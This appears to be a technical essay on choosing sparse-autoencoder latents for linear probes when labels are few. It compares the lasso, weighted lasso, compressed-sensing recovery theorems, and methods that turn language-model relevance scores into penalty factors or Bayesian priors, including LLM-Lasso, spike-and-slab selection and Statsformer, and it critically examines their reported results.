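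All the tests used simulated data or ordinary data tables, and none used neural network features. In one simulation with 300 examples and 1,000 features, the lasso selected 54 features on average and uniLasso selected 15, with test errors of 0.55 and 0.59 respectively. In that simulation, 100 features affected the outcome, so uniLasso missed at least 85 of them on average. In a setting designed to suit uniLasso, it found 70 per cent of the relevant features and wrongly selected 2.5 per cent of the irrelevant ones, while the lasso found 74 per cent and wrongly selected 13.5 per cent. Sparser models are easier to read, but someone who wants to know where a network represents a concept may care more about the missing features.

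### Few labels and many latents

With 100 labels, the typical chance correlation rises to 0.1. Among 16,000 irrelevant and independent latents, about 40 would exceed 0.3 in absolute value by chance. The latent that stood out with 1,024 examples would then rank around 40th, and a probe limited to 16 latents would usually omit it. A larger SAE makes this worse, because each extra latent could also correlate with the labels by chance. The adaptive lasso can't correct for these chance correlations, because its penalty factors come from the same labels as the final fit. Reusing the labels also inflates any accuracy measured on them.

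A small sample can support quite different selections. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a cancer study with 559 biomarkers and 81 patients, in which the lasso selected 12 biomarkers and uniLasso selected 9. The two models were about equally accurate on held-out patients, with four and three errors respectively, but they shared only two biomarkers.

Even a single method can select different features from different random samples of one dataset. The same authors split data on the prices of 205 cars at random, fitted a model to two-thirds of the cars, and repeated this 50 times. For each pair of models, they divided the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either model. The median was about 60 per cent for the lasso and over 80 per cent for uniLasso. The data had only about 25 predictors, several times fewer than the cars in each sample. A probe trained on scarce labels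 has more candidate features than labelled examples, and some candidates are near-copies because no one designed them to be distinct.

The list of candidate latents is itself unstable. Oozeer and colleagues cite evidence that two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points learn only partly overlapping sets of latents. A researcher who retrains the SAE may find that the selected latent has no counterpart in the new dictionary, and extra labels for the concept would not prevent this.

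## The case for weighting penalties by outside knowledge

When labels are scarce, knowledge about what the latents respond to can make up for some of the missing evidence. In the earlier example of a probe with 100 labels and 16,000 independent latents, chance correlations with the label are typically about 0.1. A researcher who treats every latent alike and wants fewer than one false selection on average must set the correlation threshold at about 0.40. A relevant latent with a true correlation of 0.3 passes that threshold only about 15 per cent of the time.

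Suppose that descriptions of the latents mark 160 of them as plausible. The researcher can lower the threshold for those to 0.30 and raise it for the other 15,840 to 0.42, and the expected number of false selections stays at about 0.85. If the relevant latent is among the 160, its chance of selection rises to 50 per cent. If it isn't, its chance falls to about 12 per cent. Weighting therefore improves the overall chance of selecting the relevant latent if the 160 have more than about a 9 per cent chance of including it. A random list of that length would include it 1 per cent of the time, so the descriptions have to be better than random but can still be wrong far more often than right. Because very large chance correlations are rare, a slightly stricter threshold for the many implausible latents removes about as many false selections as a much looser one adds among the plausible few.

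Geneticists, who often have data on thousands of genes from few patients, have used this approach for longer. Bergersen, Glad and Lyng (2011), in *Weighted Lasso with Data Integration*, computed penalty factors from external data about each gene and applied the weighted lasso to two cancer datasets. In their simulations, the weighted lasso selected variables and predicted outcomes better than the lasso and the adaptive lasso, whose weights come from the same data as the final fit. They report this advantage when the external information is at least partly relevant, which leaves open what happens when it is wrong.

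### A wrong prior on two features

An example shows how a wrong prior harms feature selection. Let features A and B be uncorrelated and have unit norm, and set λ = 1. Feature A is relevant and has z = 1.5. Feature B is irrelevant and has z = 0.6 by chance. The prior wrongly favors B, with a penalty factor of 2 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Penalty factors (A, B) | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
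|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Wrong (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Square roots of the wrong factors (1.41, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0 |

Equal penalty factors keep A and drop B, while the wrong factors do the opposite. Taking the square roots of the wrong factors, equivalent to lowering the trust exponent η from 1 to 0.5, restores the correct selection, although A is barely selected.

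Changing λ would not have corrected the fit with the wrong factors. As λ falls, uncorrelated features enter in decreasing order of |z_j|/w_j, which is 0.75 for A and 1.2 for B, so B always enters first. A wrong prior reverses the order of two features when the ratio of their penalty factors exceeds the ratio of their evidence. Here those ratios are 4 and 2.5. Taking square roots of the factors reduces their ratio to 2, so A enters first.

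Taking square roots of the penalty factors can also lead to the wrong choice. If B were the relevant feature and A only appeared relevant by accident, then with the same numbers, using the full factors would correctly select B, while using their square roots would select A. A researcher who doesn't know how good the prior is can't tell from this example which exponent to use, but can tune it on the data.

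More data can also overcome the wrong factors. For a relevant feature of unit norm, z grows with √n, while the chance part of z stays about the same size. With four times as many examples, A would have z ≈ 3 and B would still be at about 0.6. The evidence ratio would then be about 5, and any λ between 1.2 and 1.5 would select A alone. In general, for a fixed λ, a penalty factor of w multiplies the number of examples a relevant feature needs by w². A wrong factor of 2 therefore quadruples the examples needed, and a correct factor of 0.5 cuts them to a quarter.

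Outside knowledge can also help in cases where more data does not. In the sports example, the lasso with equal factors selected the general sports latent however many examples it had. Someone who knows that the concept covers only football and baseball could set w₁ = w₂ = 0.8 and w₃ = 1. This mild preference stops the lasso from selecting the general latent, because 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.96, which is less than w₃. But a language model that rates relevance from descriptions might well rate the general latent higher, which would make the error worse.

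### A theorem about partly correct lists

These examples have only two or three features. Friedlander, Mansour and colleagues (2010), in *Recovering Compressively Sampled Signals Using Partial Support Information*, proved a result for any number of them. Their field is compressed sensing, in which engineers reconstruct a signal, such as an image, from fewer measurements than it has entries. The algebra is the same as for a linear probe: y = Xβ + e, where X now has more columns than rows and the noise e has length at most ε. The prior is a list L of features that may belong to the support. The method picks the coefficients b that minimise

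Σ w_j|b_j| subject to ‖Xb − y‖₂ ≤ ε

with w_j = ω for features on the list, w_j = 1 for all others, and ω between 0 and 1. For a suitable λ this gives the same solution as the weighted lasso.

Let T be the set of the k largest coefficients of β, which is the support if β has exactly k non-zero coefficients. The list L has relative size ρ = |L|/k and accuracy α, the share of its members that belong to T. If k = 10 and the list contains 10 features, 7 of them in T, then ρ = 1 and α = 0.7.

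The theorem also needs an assumption about X, called the restricted isometry property. The constant δ_m is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_m)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Xu‖² ≤ (1 + δ_m)‖u‖²

holds for every vector u with at most m non-zero entries. If δ_m is close to 0, any m columns of X are nearly uncorrelated and have nearly unit norm. Now define

c = ω + (1 − ω)√(1 + ρ − 2αρ)

and suppose that for some a > 1, with ak a whole number and a ≥ (1 − α)ρ,

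δ_{ak} + (a/c²)·δ_{(a+1)k} < a/c² − 1

Then the estimate β̂ satisfies

‖β̂ − β‖₂ ≤ C₀ε + (C₁/√k)·(ω‖β − β_k‖₁ + (1 − ω)‖β_R‖₁)

Here β_k keeps only the k largest coefficients of β, and β_R keeps only those outside both T and the list. C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on X, ω, α and ρ. If β has exactly k non-zero coefficients, every term after C₀ε is zero. If there is also no noise, the method recovers β exactly.

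The prior affects the condition only through c, and a smaller c makes the condition easier to meet. Multiplying the expression under the square root, 1 + ρ − 2αρ, by k gives the number of mistakes in the list, which are the relevant features it omits and the irrelevant ones it includes. An empty list has k mistakes because it omits all k relevant features. The expression is below 1 exactly when α > 0.5, whatever the list's length, so α > 0.5 means that the list is closer to the true support than an empty list would be.

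At α = 0.5 the guarantee is the same as for equal weights. Friedlander and colleagues show that, for any ω below 1, C₀ and C₁ are smaller than with equal weights if and only if α > 0.5. They also give a simpler sufficient condition, δ_{(a+1)k} < (a − c²)/(a + c²). The table gives its right-hand side for a = 3 and ρ = 1. Higher values are better because they allow more correlation between columns. Equal weights give 0.50 throughout.

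| Accuracy α | Limit on δ_{4k} at ω = 0 | At ω = 0.2 | At ω = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

For α = 0.7 and ω = 0.2, the paper prints 0.763, which doesn't follow from its formula. When the weight is close to 1, a good list helps little and a bad one does little harm. The noise constant C₀ shows the same pattern. If δ_{3k} and δ_{4k} are both 0.1, C₀ is about 9.2 with equal weights. At ω = 0.2, it falls to 6.5 for a 70 per cent accurate list and rises to 13 for a 30 per cent accurate one.

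*Non-Convex Compressed Sensing Using Partial Support Information* (Ghadermarzy, Mansour and Yılmaz, 2013) extended the theorem to penalties of the form Σ|b_j|^p with p < 1, which approximate the number of selected features more closely. The accuracy at which weighting starts to improve the guarantee is still one half.

### Why one half is not a general rule for probes

The theorem doesn't justify using a prior whenever more than half of the features it favours are relevant. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery can succeed when the condition fails. Its constants belong to an upper bound on the error, and proving that one method does better than the other on a given dataset would require a lower bound on the worse method's error or an exact formula. The theorem also bounds only the error in the coefficients. With noise, a probe can have coefficients close to the true ones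 and still include several irrelevant features.

SAE latents are also unlikely to satisfy the assumption about X. If two latents of unit norm have correlation r, the vector u with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 gives ‖Xu‖² = 1 − r, so δ_m is at least r for every m ≥ 2. A single pair with a correlation of 0.98 is therefore enough to exceed every limit in the table above. With a = 3, ρ = 1 and ω = 0, the simpler condition could allow such a pair only if the list were more than 98 per cent accurate. Latents that are not near-copies can also make δ_m large. In the sports example, no correlation exceeds 0.6, yet the three latents together make δ₃ at least 0.85.

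Mansour and Saab (2018), in *Recovery Analysis for Weighted ℓ1-Minimization Using a Null Space Property*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient when there is no noise. It concerns every non-zero vector h with Xh = 0, which is a change in the coefficients that leaves the predictions exactly as they were. If T is the support and S is the set of features that the list gets wrong, the weighted method recovers every β with support T exactly when

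ω‖h_T‖₁ + (1 − ω)‖h_S‖₁ < ‖h_{Tᶜ}‖₁

for all such h, where Tᶜ is the set of features outside T.

Under this condition, which features the prior gets wrong can matter more than how many. Suppose one of the two identical French latents is relevant and the pair is the only ambiguity in the data. Then h is 1 for the relevant latent, −1 for its copy and 0 elsewhere. With equal weights, both sides of the inequality are 1 and recovery fails. If the list includes the relevant latent but not the copy, the left side drops to ω, and any ω below 1 is enough for recovery, even though identical columns completely violate the restricted isometry assumption. If the list includes the copy instead, the left side is 2 − ω and recovery fails. A list with nine correct features out of ten can therefore still lead to the wrong French latent if its one mistake is the copy.

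A list can still help when most of it is wrong. In the opening example with 160 plausible latents and one relevant one, α was at most 0.006, but the list raised the chance of finding the relevant latent from about 15 to 50 per cent. That calculation assumed independent chance correlations and only a mild difference in thresholds, whereas the theorem covers the least favourable β and noise. A probe on real latents probably falls between these cases.

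### Simulations at several accuracies

Mansour and Saab also worked out how many measurements the weighted method needs when the matrix entries are independent Gaussian numbers. Ignoring constant factors, the method needs about k·ln(ep/k) with equal weights, where p is the number of features. With ω = 0 and a list containing s mistakes, about k + s·ln(ep/k) are enough. For p = 16,000, k = 10 and s = 4, these formulas give 84 and 44.

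Their bound is lowest at ω = 1 − α, so a list that is 70 per cent accurate should get a weight of 0.3. Setting ω = 1 − α reduces the main quantity in the bound from k to (1 − α²ρ)k. For a list as long as the support, the reduction is 49 per cent at α = 0.7 but only 1 per cent at α = 0.1. Too low a weight on a poor list can make this quantity larger than it would be with equal weights, which at α = 0.1 happens for any weight below 0.8.

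They then ran simulations with 500 features and between 50 and 250 measurements. For each setting they drew 50 random matrices and sparse signals without noise, and gave the weighted method a list of k features with an accuracy of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. At all four accuracies, the weighted method could handle harder problems than the unweighted one while still recovering the signal exactly in more than 85 per cent of runs. This is direct evidence that a list can be useful when most of its members are wrong, at least when the columns are close to uncorrelated.

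However, Mansour and Saab set the weight to 1 − α in every run, so it always matched the list's accuracy, α, which someone fitting a probe doesn't know. Friedlander and colleagues had earlier tried weights that did not match the accuracy, in simulations with 500 features, 40 of them relevant. Without noise, ω = 0 was best for lists that were at least 50 per cent accurate. For less accurate lists, the best weight moved towards 1 when there were few measurements. With noise, intermediate weights were generally best, even for some lists that were more than 50 per cent accurate, although the constants in the theorem favour ω = 0 for those lists.

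They suggest an explanation that probably applies to probes too. When the data are too weak to recover the whole support, the relevant accuracy is the share of the list that falls within the smaller set of coefficients large enough to recover. A list can be 70 per cent accurate for the full support but less than 50 per cent accurate for that smaller set. In that case, lowering ω enlarges the constant in the error bound but also reduces the penalty on relevant features outside the smaller set, and some weight between 0 and 1 balances the two. On recordings of two speakers, an intermediate weight again gave the best reconstruction. On a video, with a list taken from the two previous frames, ω = 0.5 improved picture quality by about one decibel over equal weights with the same number of measurements.

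### Hard filters

Another way to use prior knowledge is to discard implausible features before fitting. This is equivalent to giving every discarded feature an infinite penalty factor. If a filter had removed feature A in the two-feature example, no number of additional labels could have brought it back. *Variable Selection Incorporating Prior Constraint Information into Lasso* (Zheng, Song and Shi, 2007) proposes using prior knowledge to constrain the coefficients, which can be just as binding. One of its examples requires the coefficients for prices and income in a model of electricity demand to be non-negative. Its argument for the method assumes that the true coefficients satisfy the constraints.

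Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, built a filter from GPT-3, a language model by OpenAI. Their prompt described the prediction task, gave a few worked examples with explanations, and then supplied the name and description of one variable. The model had to complete the prompt with Y if the variable was important and N if it was not. The score was

log p(Y) − log p(N)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer, and the filter kept only the variables whose score exceeded a chosen threshold.

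To test the filter, Choi and colleagues mixed columns from unrelated datasets. Adding columns from a census dataset on income to a breast cancer dataset lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.4 to 85.1 per cent, and filtering the columns brought it back to 89.4. The filter separated the two sets of columns completely in three other mixtures, but here it kept a few census columns, such as age and gender. Age and gender are sensible predictors of breast cancer in general, but these columns described other people and so carried no information about the patients. The filter could not detect this because it used only the columns' names and descriptions.

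A more realistic test used 281 variables from the US census to predict whether a Californian's commute takes more than 20 minutes. The filter kept 59 of the variables.

| Variables used | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Random 59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Lasso | not reported | 0.95 | 0.96 | not reported |
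| GPT-3 filter | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The method Choi and colleagues propose does much better than random selection, but only slightly better than using every variable, except with the random forest. They write that it outperforms all baselines, but it ties with the lasso on both classifiers for which they report a lasso result.

In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) used the text that the model writes instead of its answer probabilities, which providers of commercial models often don't expose. They tried several ways of asking the model to select features. In one, the model scores each feature from 0 to 1 without seeing the others, and the researcher keeps the k features with the highest scores. In another, it ranks the whole list at once. In a sequential version, it picks one feature at a time and is told after each pick how well a classifier using the features chosen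 so far did in cross-validation, so this version uses the labels indirectly.

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama-2 on datasets from areas such as finance, healthcare and criminal justice. When they kept the top 30 per cent of features by GPT-4's scores, classification performance was competitive with that of the best data-driven method for each dataset, although GPT-4 had seen only the names of the features and the target. Scores from larger models also generally agreed better with standard statistical measures of importance. Li, Tan and Liu (2024) compared selection from descriptions with selection from sample values in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, and also found the descriptions effective and robust.

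Jeong and colleagues call their result counterintuitive, because datasets with the same feature names can have entirely different distributions. As with the random neurons, good test performance is only weak evidence that the selected features are the right ones. Jeong and colleagues suggest that scoring features one at a time captures how well each predicts the target by itself. Such a score doesn't settle whether a feature is in the support, since the model assigns it without information about the other features.

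One advantage of filters over weights is that they can work before any data exist. Jeong and colleagues propose using them to decide which medical tests or survey questions are worth paying for. This advantage matters little for a probe on latents, because running an SAE on a text produces the values of all its latents at once. A filter also makes the later fit faster, but a weighted lasso would be faster too if it were run on a preselected set broad enough to include doubtful latents.

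The survey *Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (2024) warns that feature selection by language models can be biased, and repeats Jeong and colleagues' advice to combine it with data-driven methods or human review. Turning the model's scores into penalty factors is one way to do this, but the factors have to stay moderate. A score of exactly 0 gives an infinite factor for any positive η, which excludes the latent just as a filter would. The prompt in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* avoids this by setting the lowest score at 0.1. Even so, at η = 1 a relevant latent with that score has a penalty factor of 10, and detecting it takes 100 times as many labels as it would with a factor of 1. At η = 0.5 it takes 10 times as many.

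## The case for learning how far to trust the prior

A researcher rarely knows the best trust exponent η in advance, but it is only one number. Although a hundred labels are too few to determine the coefficients of 16,000 latents, they may be enough to test whether the scores as a whole improve the fit. A researcher can therefore try several values of η, always including 0, and use the labels to choose between them or average over them. The fit then benefits from the scores if they are good, and should move back towards equal penalty factors if they are bad.

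Researchers have built this idea into a cross-validated lasso, a Bayesian model and an ensemble of several kinds of predictor. They tested these methods on genetic data, medical records and other tabular data, but not on neural network features.

### Choosing η by cross-validation

Zhang, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, choose η by cross-validation. On their cancer datasets the procedure had four steps.

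1. A language model receives the names of the genes and a description of the task, and gives each gene a penalty from 0.1 to 1, with low values for important genes. In a version with retrieval, the prompt also includes passages from OMIM, a database of human genes and diseases.
2. The researchers add 2 to every penalty, which moves the range to between 2.1 and 3, and raise the result to the power η to get w_j. The importance score v_j is then 1 divided by the shifted penalty.
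3. They split the training data into five parts. For each whole number η from 0 to a maximum, they fit the weighted lasso on four parts and measure its error on the fifth, and they rotate the parts until each has served as the test.
4. They plot the error against the number of selected genes, and keep the η whose curve has the largest area between it and the lasso's curve above it.

Adding 2 limits how much the penalty factors can differ. In the two tasks with scores from OpenAI's o1, η could only be 0 or 1, so the largest penalty factor was at most 3/2.1 = 1.43 times the smallest. In the task with scores from GPT-4o, η could reach 4 and the ratio could reach 4.2.

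Two of the tasks used a lymphoma dataset with expression levels for 1,592 genes. The dataset was unpublished, so the language models cannot have memorised it. These tasks were to distinguish diffuse large B-cell lymphoma from follicular lymphoma (130 samples) and from mantle cell lymphoma (161 samples). The third task was to distinguish two types of lung cancer in a public dataset of 1,017 samples and 1,000 genes. Over ten random splits, LLM-Lasso with retrieval misclassified fewer samples than the lasso and the other baselines, using fewer genes.

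With GPT-4o's scores, it also favoured genes such as BCL2 and BCL6, which earlier studies link to follicular lymphoma becoming the more aggressive type. The lasso did not select them consistently. With o1's scores, the predictions were accurate, but many of the selected genes had little connection to the lymphoma literature. Zhang, Goto and colleagues could not explain this, but it fits the earlier results showing that good predictions are weak evidence that a method has found the right features.

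The LLM-Lasso paper tested what happens when GPT-4o's scores are wrong by replacing the names of the 800 genes that appeared most relevant in OMIM with random strings, leaving the expression data unchanged. GPT-4o made up reasons for its scores, for example that the non-existent gene PC6LOW helps regulate the cell cycle. LLM-Lasso still classified about as accurately as the lasso. Selecting genes by GPT-4o's scores alone, as in LLM-Select, did noticeably worse than selecting them at random.

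This is good evidence that the labels can limit the damage from invented scores. It is weaker evidence that cross-validation limits the damage, because penalty factors that differ at most about fourfold cannot do as much damage as a filter, whatever η cross-validation picks.

### Spike-and-slab selection

Skinner and colleagues object that cross-validation is noisy when examples are few, so it can settle on an η that relies too heavily on the scores. Their alternative, the LLM Sparsity Prior, puts the scores into a Bayesian method called spike-and-slab selection. The indicators γ_j, which mark the features in the support, are now unknown:

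γ_j = 1 with probability θ_j

β_j = 0 if γ_j = 0, and β_j ~ N(0, τσ²) if γ_j = 1

The "spike" is the exact zero and the "slab" is the wide normal distribution, where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ sets the width. The usual version gives every feature the same inclusion probability s. The LLM Sparsity Prior uses

θ_j = s · v_j^η / ((1/p) Σ_k v_k^η)

Dividing by the mean over all p features keeps the average inclusion probability at s, and setting η = 0 gives θ_j = s for every feature. The language model scores each feature from 1 to 5 and doesn't have to estimate how many are relevant, because s controls that.

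Suppose p = 1,000 and s = 0.02, and the language model gives 20 features a score of 5 and the rest a score of 1. At η = 1, the mean score is (20·5 + 980·1)/1,000 = 1.08, so a feature scored 5 has θ = 0.02·5/1.08 = 0.093. At η = 2, the mean squared score is 1.48. A common rule selects a feature if its posterior probability of inclusion is at least one half, which requires the data to favour inclusion by a factor of at least (1 − θ)/θ.

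| η | θ at score 5 | θ at score 1 | Odds needed at score 5 | Odds needed at score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 49 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.019 | 9.8 | 53 |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 73 |

The expected number of features in the model is 20 in all three rows. At η = 2, about 7 of them should come from the favoured 20, compared with 0.4 at η = 0. Each feature with a score of 1 loses little because the loss is spread across so many of them. If only ten features had a score of 5, θ would exceed 1 for any η above about 2.9, so the method has to cap η in such cases.

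These odds correspond to fairly mild thresholds. Take features of unit norm, noise with standard deviation 1, and a slab variance of 100 on this scale, which corresponds to τ = 1 and 100 examples. If the other features' contributions are known, the data favour including feature j by odds of

exp(½z_j²·100/101)/√101

With η = 0, the odds reach 49 at |z_j| = 3.54. With η = 2, this threshold is 2.45 for a favoured feature and 3.65 for any other. In the weighted lasso with the same scores and the same η, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 25. The odds grow exponentially with z_j², so a large change in θ moves the threshold only slightly, whereas a penalty factor multiplies the threshold directly. Much of the Bayesian version's resistance to bad scores probably comes from this difference rather than from a better choice of η.

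### How the labels change η

Before seeing the data, Skinner and colleagues give η = 0 a probability of one half and divide the other half equally among ten positive values. The labels depend on η only through which features are in the model. By Bayes' rule, then,

p(η | γ, y) ∝ p(y | γ)·p(γ | η)·p(η) ∝ p(γ | η)·p(η)

because p(y | γ) is the same for every η. The remaining term is

p(γ | η) = Π_j θ_j^γ_j · (1 − θ_j)^(1 − γ_j)

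A value of η becomes more probable if it gives high inclusion probabilities to the features currently in the model and low ones to the rest. The algorithm alternates tens of thousands of times between drawing a set of features given η and the labels, and drawing η given that set.

In the same example, s is still 0.02, five features are currently in the model, and η can only be 0, 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The table gives the new probabilities of η.

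| Favoured features among the five | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| One | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

Five features chosen at random would include 0.1 favoured ones on average, so finding even one favoured feature is some evidence that the scores are informative. If none of the five is favoured, the probability that η = 0 rises only from 50 to 75 per cent, but high values of η become very unlikely.

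The result averages over all these draws, so weak evidence about η leaves considerable weight on η = 0. Cross-validation instead picks a single η, however small its advantage. A feature's final inclusion probability is the share of draws in which it appears. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Genetic Effect Sizes and PK Parameters* (2026), which applies spike-and-slab selection to genetic effects on how the body processes drugs, warns against reading such probabilities as p-values. An inclusion probability is a degree of belief given the model and the prior, so a feature's probability can be high mainly because its score was high.

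Skinner and colleagues also apply their prior to the spike-and-slab lasso, which uses a narrow Laplace distribution for the spike and a wide one for the slab. This version searches for the single most probable fit and uses the most probable η at each step, so it doesn't average over fits or values of η.

### A guarantee for prediction

Cross-validation can also combine fits instead of choosing one. *Statsformer* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*) fits a lasso, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a support vector machine, each with η = 0, 1 and 2. For every training example, it collects predictions from models trained without that example. It then finds the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the weighted average of these predictions most accurate. Finally, it refits all the models on the full data and combines them with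 the same weights.

They prove a bound on the expected loss R of the combined predictor f̂ on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) ≤ min_π R(Σ_m π_m f̂_m) + C·A·B·√(K·ln(MK/δ)/n) + 2Δ

where the minimum runs over all possible weights π. M is the number of fitted models, K is the number of parts in the cross-validation, B is the largest possible prediction, A is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the prediction, and C is a constant. Δ measures how much refitting on the full data can change the loss. Since the models with η = 0 are among the M, the combination can be worse than the best combination without a prior only by the last two terms.

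With few labels, these terms are too large for the bound to be useful. For example, with 12 models, 5 parts, n = 100, δ = 0.05, A = 1, and predictions and losses of at most 1, the constants from the proof make the middle term about 3.5, although losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The term drops below 0.1 only with more than 120,000 examples. The actual loss from a bad prior may be much smaller than the bound, but at the sample sizes where a prior is most useful, only experiments can show this. The bound also applies to prediction, not to the support, and an average of forests and lassos doesn't select a single small set of features.

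Zhang, Sagan and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets. When they inverted all the scores, so that the least relevant features looked the most relevant, the method performed about as well as the same ensemble without a prior. With genuine scores from OpenAI's o3, the error rate fell most on a leukaemia dataset with 1,000 genes and only 189 patients, by 26 ± 9 per cent. It fell by about 4 per cent on the lung cancer data and did not change on the Nomao dataset.

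They also report that the error rate with the prior was no higher than without it in 64 to 92 per cent of the random splits. This count overstates the benefit because it treats ties as wins, so two identical methods would score 100 per cent. The 64 per cent figure was for Nomao, where the average gain was zero.

### The claim that LLM-Lasso never does worse

Zhang, Goto and colleagues claim that LLM-Lasso never does worse than the lasso, because the lasso is one of the options that cross-validation compares. Let CV(η, λ) be the cross-validation loss. Then

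min over η and λ of CV(η, λ) ≤ min over λ of CV(0, λ)

This is true because every option on the right is also on the left. But it concerns the estimated loss that the procedure minimised, and an option may have the lowest estimate partly by luck. Suppose η = 0 has a true error of 1.0, ten other values have a true error of 1.1, and cross-validation estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.1. Then η = 0 has the lowest estimate only about a third of the time. In practice the estimates come from the same examples, so their errors partly cancel when the options are compared, and wrong choices are less frequent.

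Theory offers limited help here. *On cross-validated Lasso* found few results on how the lasso behaves when cross-validation chooses even λ alone.

*Statsformer*, which shares four authors with *LLM-Lasso*, makes a more modest claim for the earlier method. In its comparison of methods, it states that LLM-Lasso falls back on the data in practice when the scores are bad, but does not credit it with a formal guarantee.

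### The 2026 simulations

Skinner and colleagues tested the claim on simulated data with 1,000 features, of which 20 were relevant, each with a coefficient of 1. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. They used either 100 or 250 examples. For each sample size, they generated scores from 1 to 5 at 25 levels of quality, ranging from random (an ℓ1 agreement of 0.5 with the true support) to perfect, and averaged the results over 500 replications.

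The experiments compared the lasso, LLM-Lasso, and the two spike-and-slab methods with and without the LLM Sparsity Prior, using F1 to judge the selected features and the sum of absolute errors to judge the coefficients. Good prior scores helped every method that used them, especially with 100 examples, where ordinary spike-and-slab selection had an F1 of 0.325 and a coefficient error of 29.78. Prior scores with an agreement of 0.9 cut that error to about a quarter of that value, and the F1 approached 1 as the prior scores became perfect.

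The methods differed when the scores were poor. When agreement was 0.7 or lower, LLM-Lasso's coefficient error was as much as 1.64 times the lasso's. The LLM Sparsity Prior did about as well as its baselines or better at every level of agreement. With random scores, its coefficient error was within 0.1 of the baseline's and its F1 within 0.005. Skinner and colleagues suggest that cross-validation wrongly keeps mediocre scores because they are partly correct.

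Staying near the baseline can be a low standard, though. Estimating every coefficient as zero would give an error of 20, lower than the 29.78 from ordinary spike-and-slab selection.

They also report how often each method included features with each score, for 100 examples and an agreement of 0.7. Combining these rates with their procedure for generating scores gives roughly the following numbers of selected features. For the spike-and-slab methods, the numbers are sums of inclusion probabilities.

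| Method | Relevant features, out of 20 | Irrelevant features, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 17.9 | 69 |
| LLM-Lasso | 14.9 | 43 |
| Spike-and-slab | 5.4 | 15 |
| Spike-and-slab with the prior | 7.1 | 13 |
| Spike-and-slab lasso | 9.7 | 7 |
| Spike-and-slab lasso with the prior | 14.1 | 4 |

LLM-Lasso missed three more relevant features than the lasso but selected 26 fewer irrelevant ones. About a quarter of its selections were relevant, compared with a fifth for the lasso. Someone who treats the selected features as a finding might therefore prefer LLM-Lasso, even at a score quality where the paper reports worse coefficients. The spike-and-slab lasso with the prior did much better than either, finding nearly as many relevant features as LLM-Lasso while selecting about a tenth as many irrelevant ones.

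LLM-Lasso's errors followed the scores closely. It never selected a relevant feature with a score of 1, while the lasso selected 90 per cent of them. It selected 36 per cent of the irrelevant features with a score of 5, compared with 7 per cent for the lasso. At this level of quality, about 69 irrelevant features and only 8 relevant ones had a score of 5. In spike-and-slab selection, adding the prior lowered the selection rate for relevant features with a score of 1 from 27 to 20 per cent, and raised the rate for irrelevant features with a score of 5 from 1.5 to 3.4 per cent.

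### Whether the set-up favours one side

The simulated LLM-Lasso used much more extreme penalty factors than the original did on gene data. Scores ranged from 1 to 5 and η took whole-number values from 0 to 10, so even η = 1 made the largest factor 5 times the smallest. At η = 10 the ratio was nearly 10 million. In the original gene experiments it never exceeded 4.2. Cross-validation in the simulations therefore could not give the scores only a little weight, which may explain much of the damage. The LLM Sparsity Prior used the same values of η, but they affect its thresholds far less.

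The order of tuning may also have hurt LLM-Lasso. The inequality behind the "never worse" claim requires a joint search over η and λ, but the simulations chose η first and then λ. Suppose that at some provisional λ the cross-validation loss is 1.0 for η = 0 (the lasso) and 0.9 for η = 1, but that the best λ for each would give 0.7 and 0.8. The two-stage search picks η = 1 and ends with a loss of 0.8, although the lasso could have reached 0.7.

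This can easily happen with scores of 1 or more, because raising η lowers every penalty factor except those equal to 1. When λ is too large, a higher η can look better only because it weakens the penalty. The original method also chooses η first, but it compares curves over the number of selected features, which removes this effect. It can still do worse than the lasso at a particular number of features.

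Correlated features make a weighted lasso more sensitive to wrong scores. In this design, regressing an irrelevant feature on the 20 relevant ones gives each relevant feature a coefficient of 0.5/(1 + 19·0.5) = 0.048. These coefficients sum to 0.95, so the irrepresentable condition just holds when the penalty factors are equal. When they are unequal, the lasso excludes an irrelevant feature only if its penalty factor w_j is at least 0.95 times the average factor of the relevant features.

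At an agreement of 0.7 and η = 1, that average is about 0.32. The condition then fails for every irrelevant feature with a score of 4 or 5, about 175 features, and more data would not help. If the features were uncorrelated, the condition would hold regardless of the scores. Testing with correlated features is reasonable for SAE latents, but latents tend to correlate in clusters rather than all equally.

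The score generator probably favours the LLM Sparsity Prior. It adds an error to each feature's perfect score, with larger errors less likely, and the errors don't depend on which features are correlated. At an agreement of 0.7, each extra point in the score multiplies the odds that a feature is relevant by about 2.4. This is close to what the Bayesian model assumes, with each score providing independent evidence about its own feature. But if a language model gives one latent the wrong score because of its description, it will probably make the same mistake on that latent's near-copies, which have similar descriptions.

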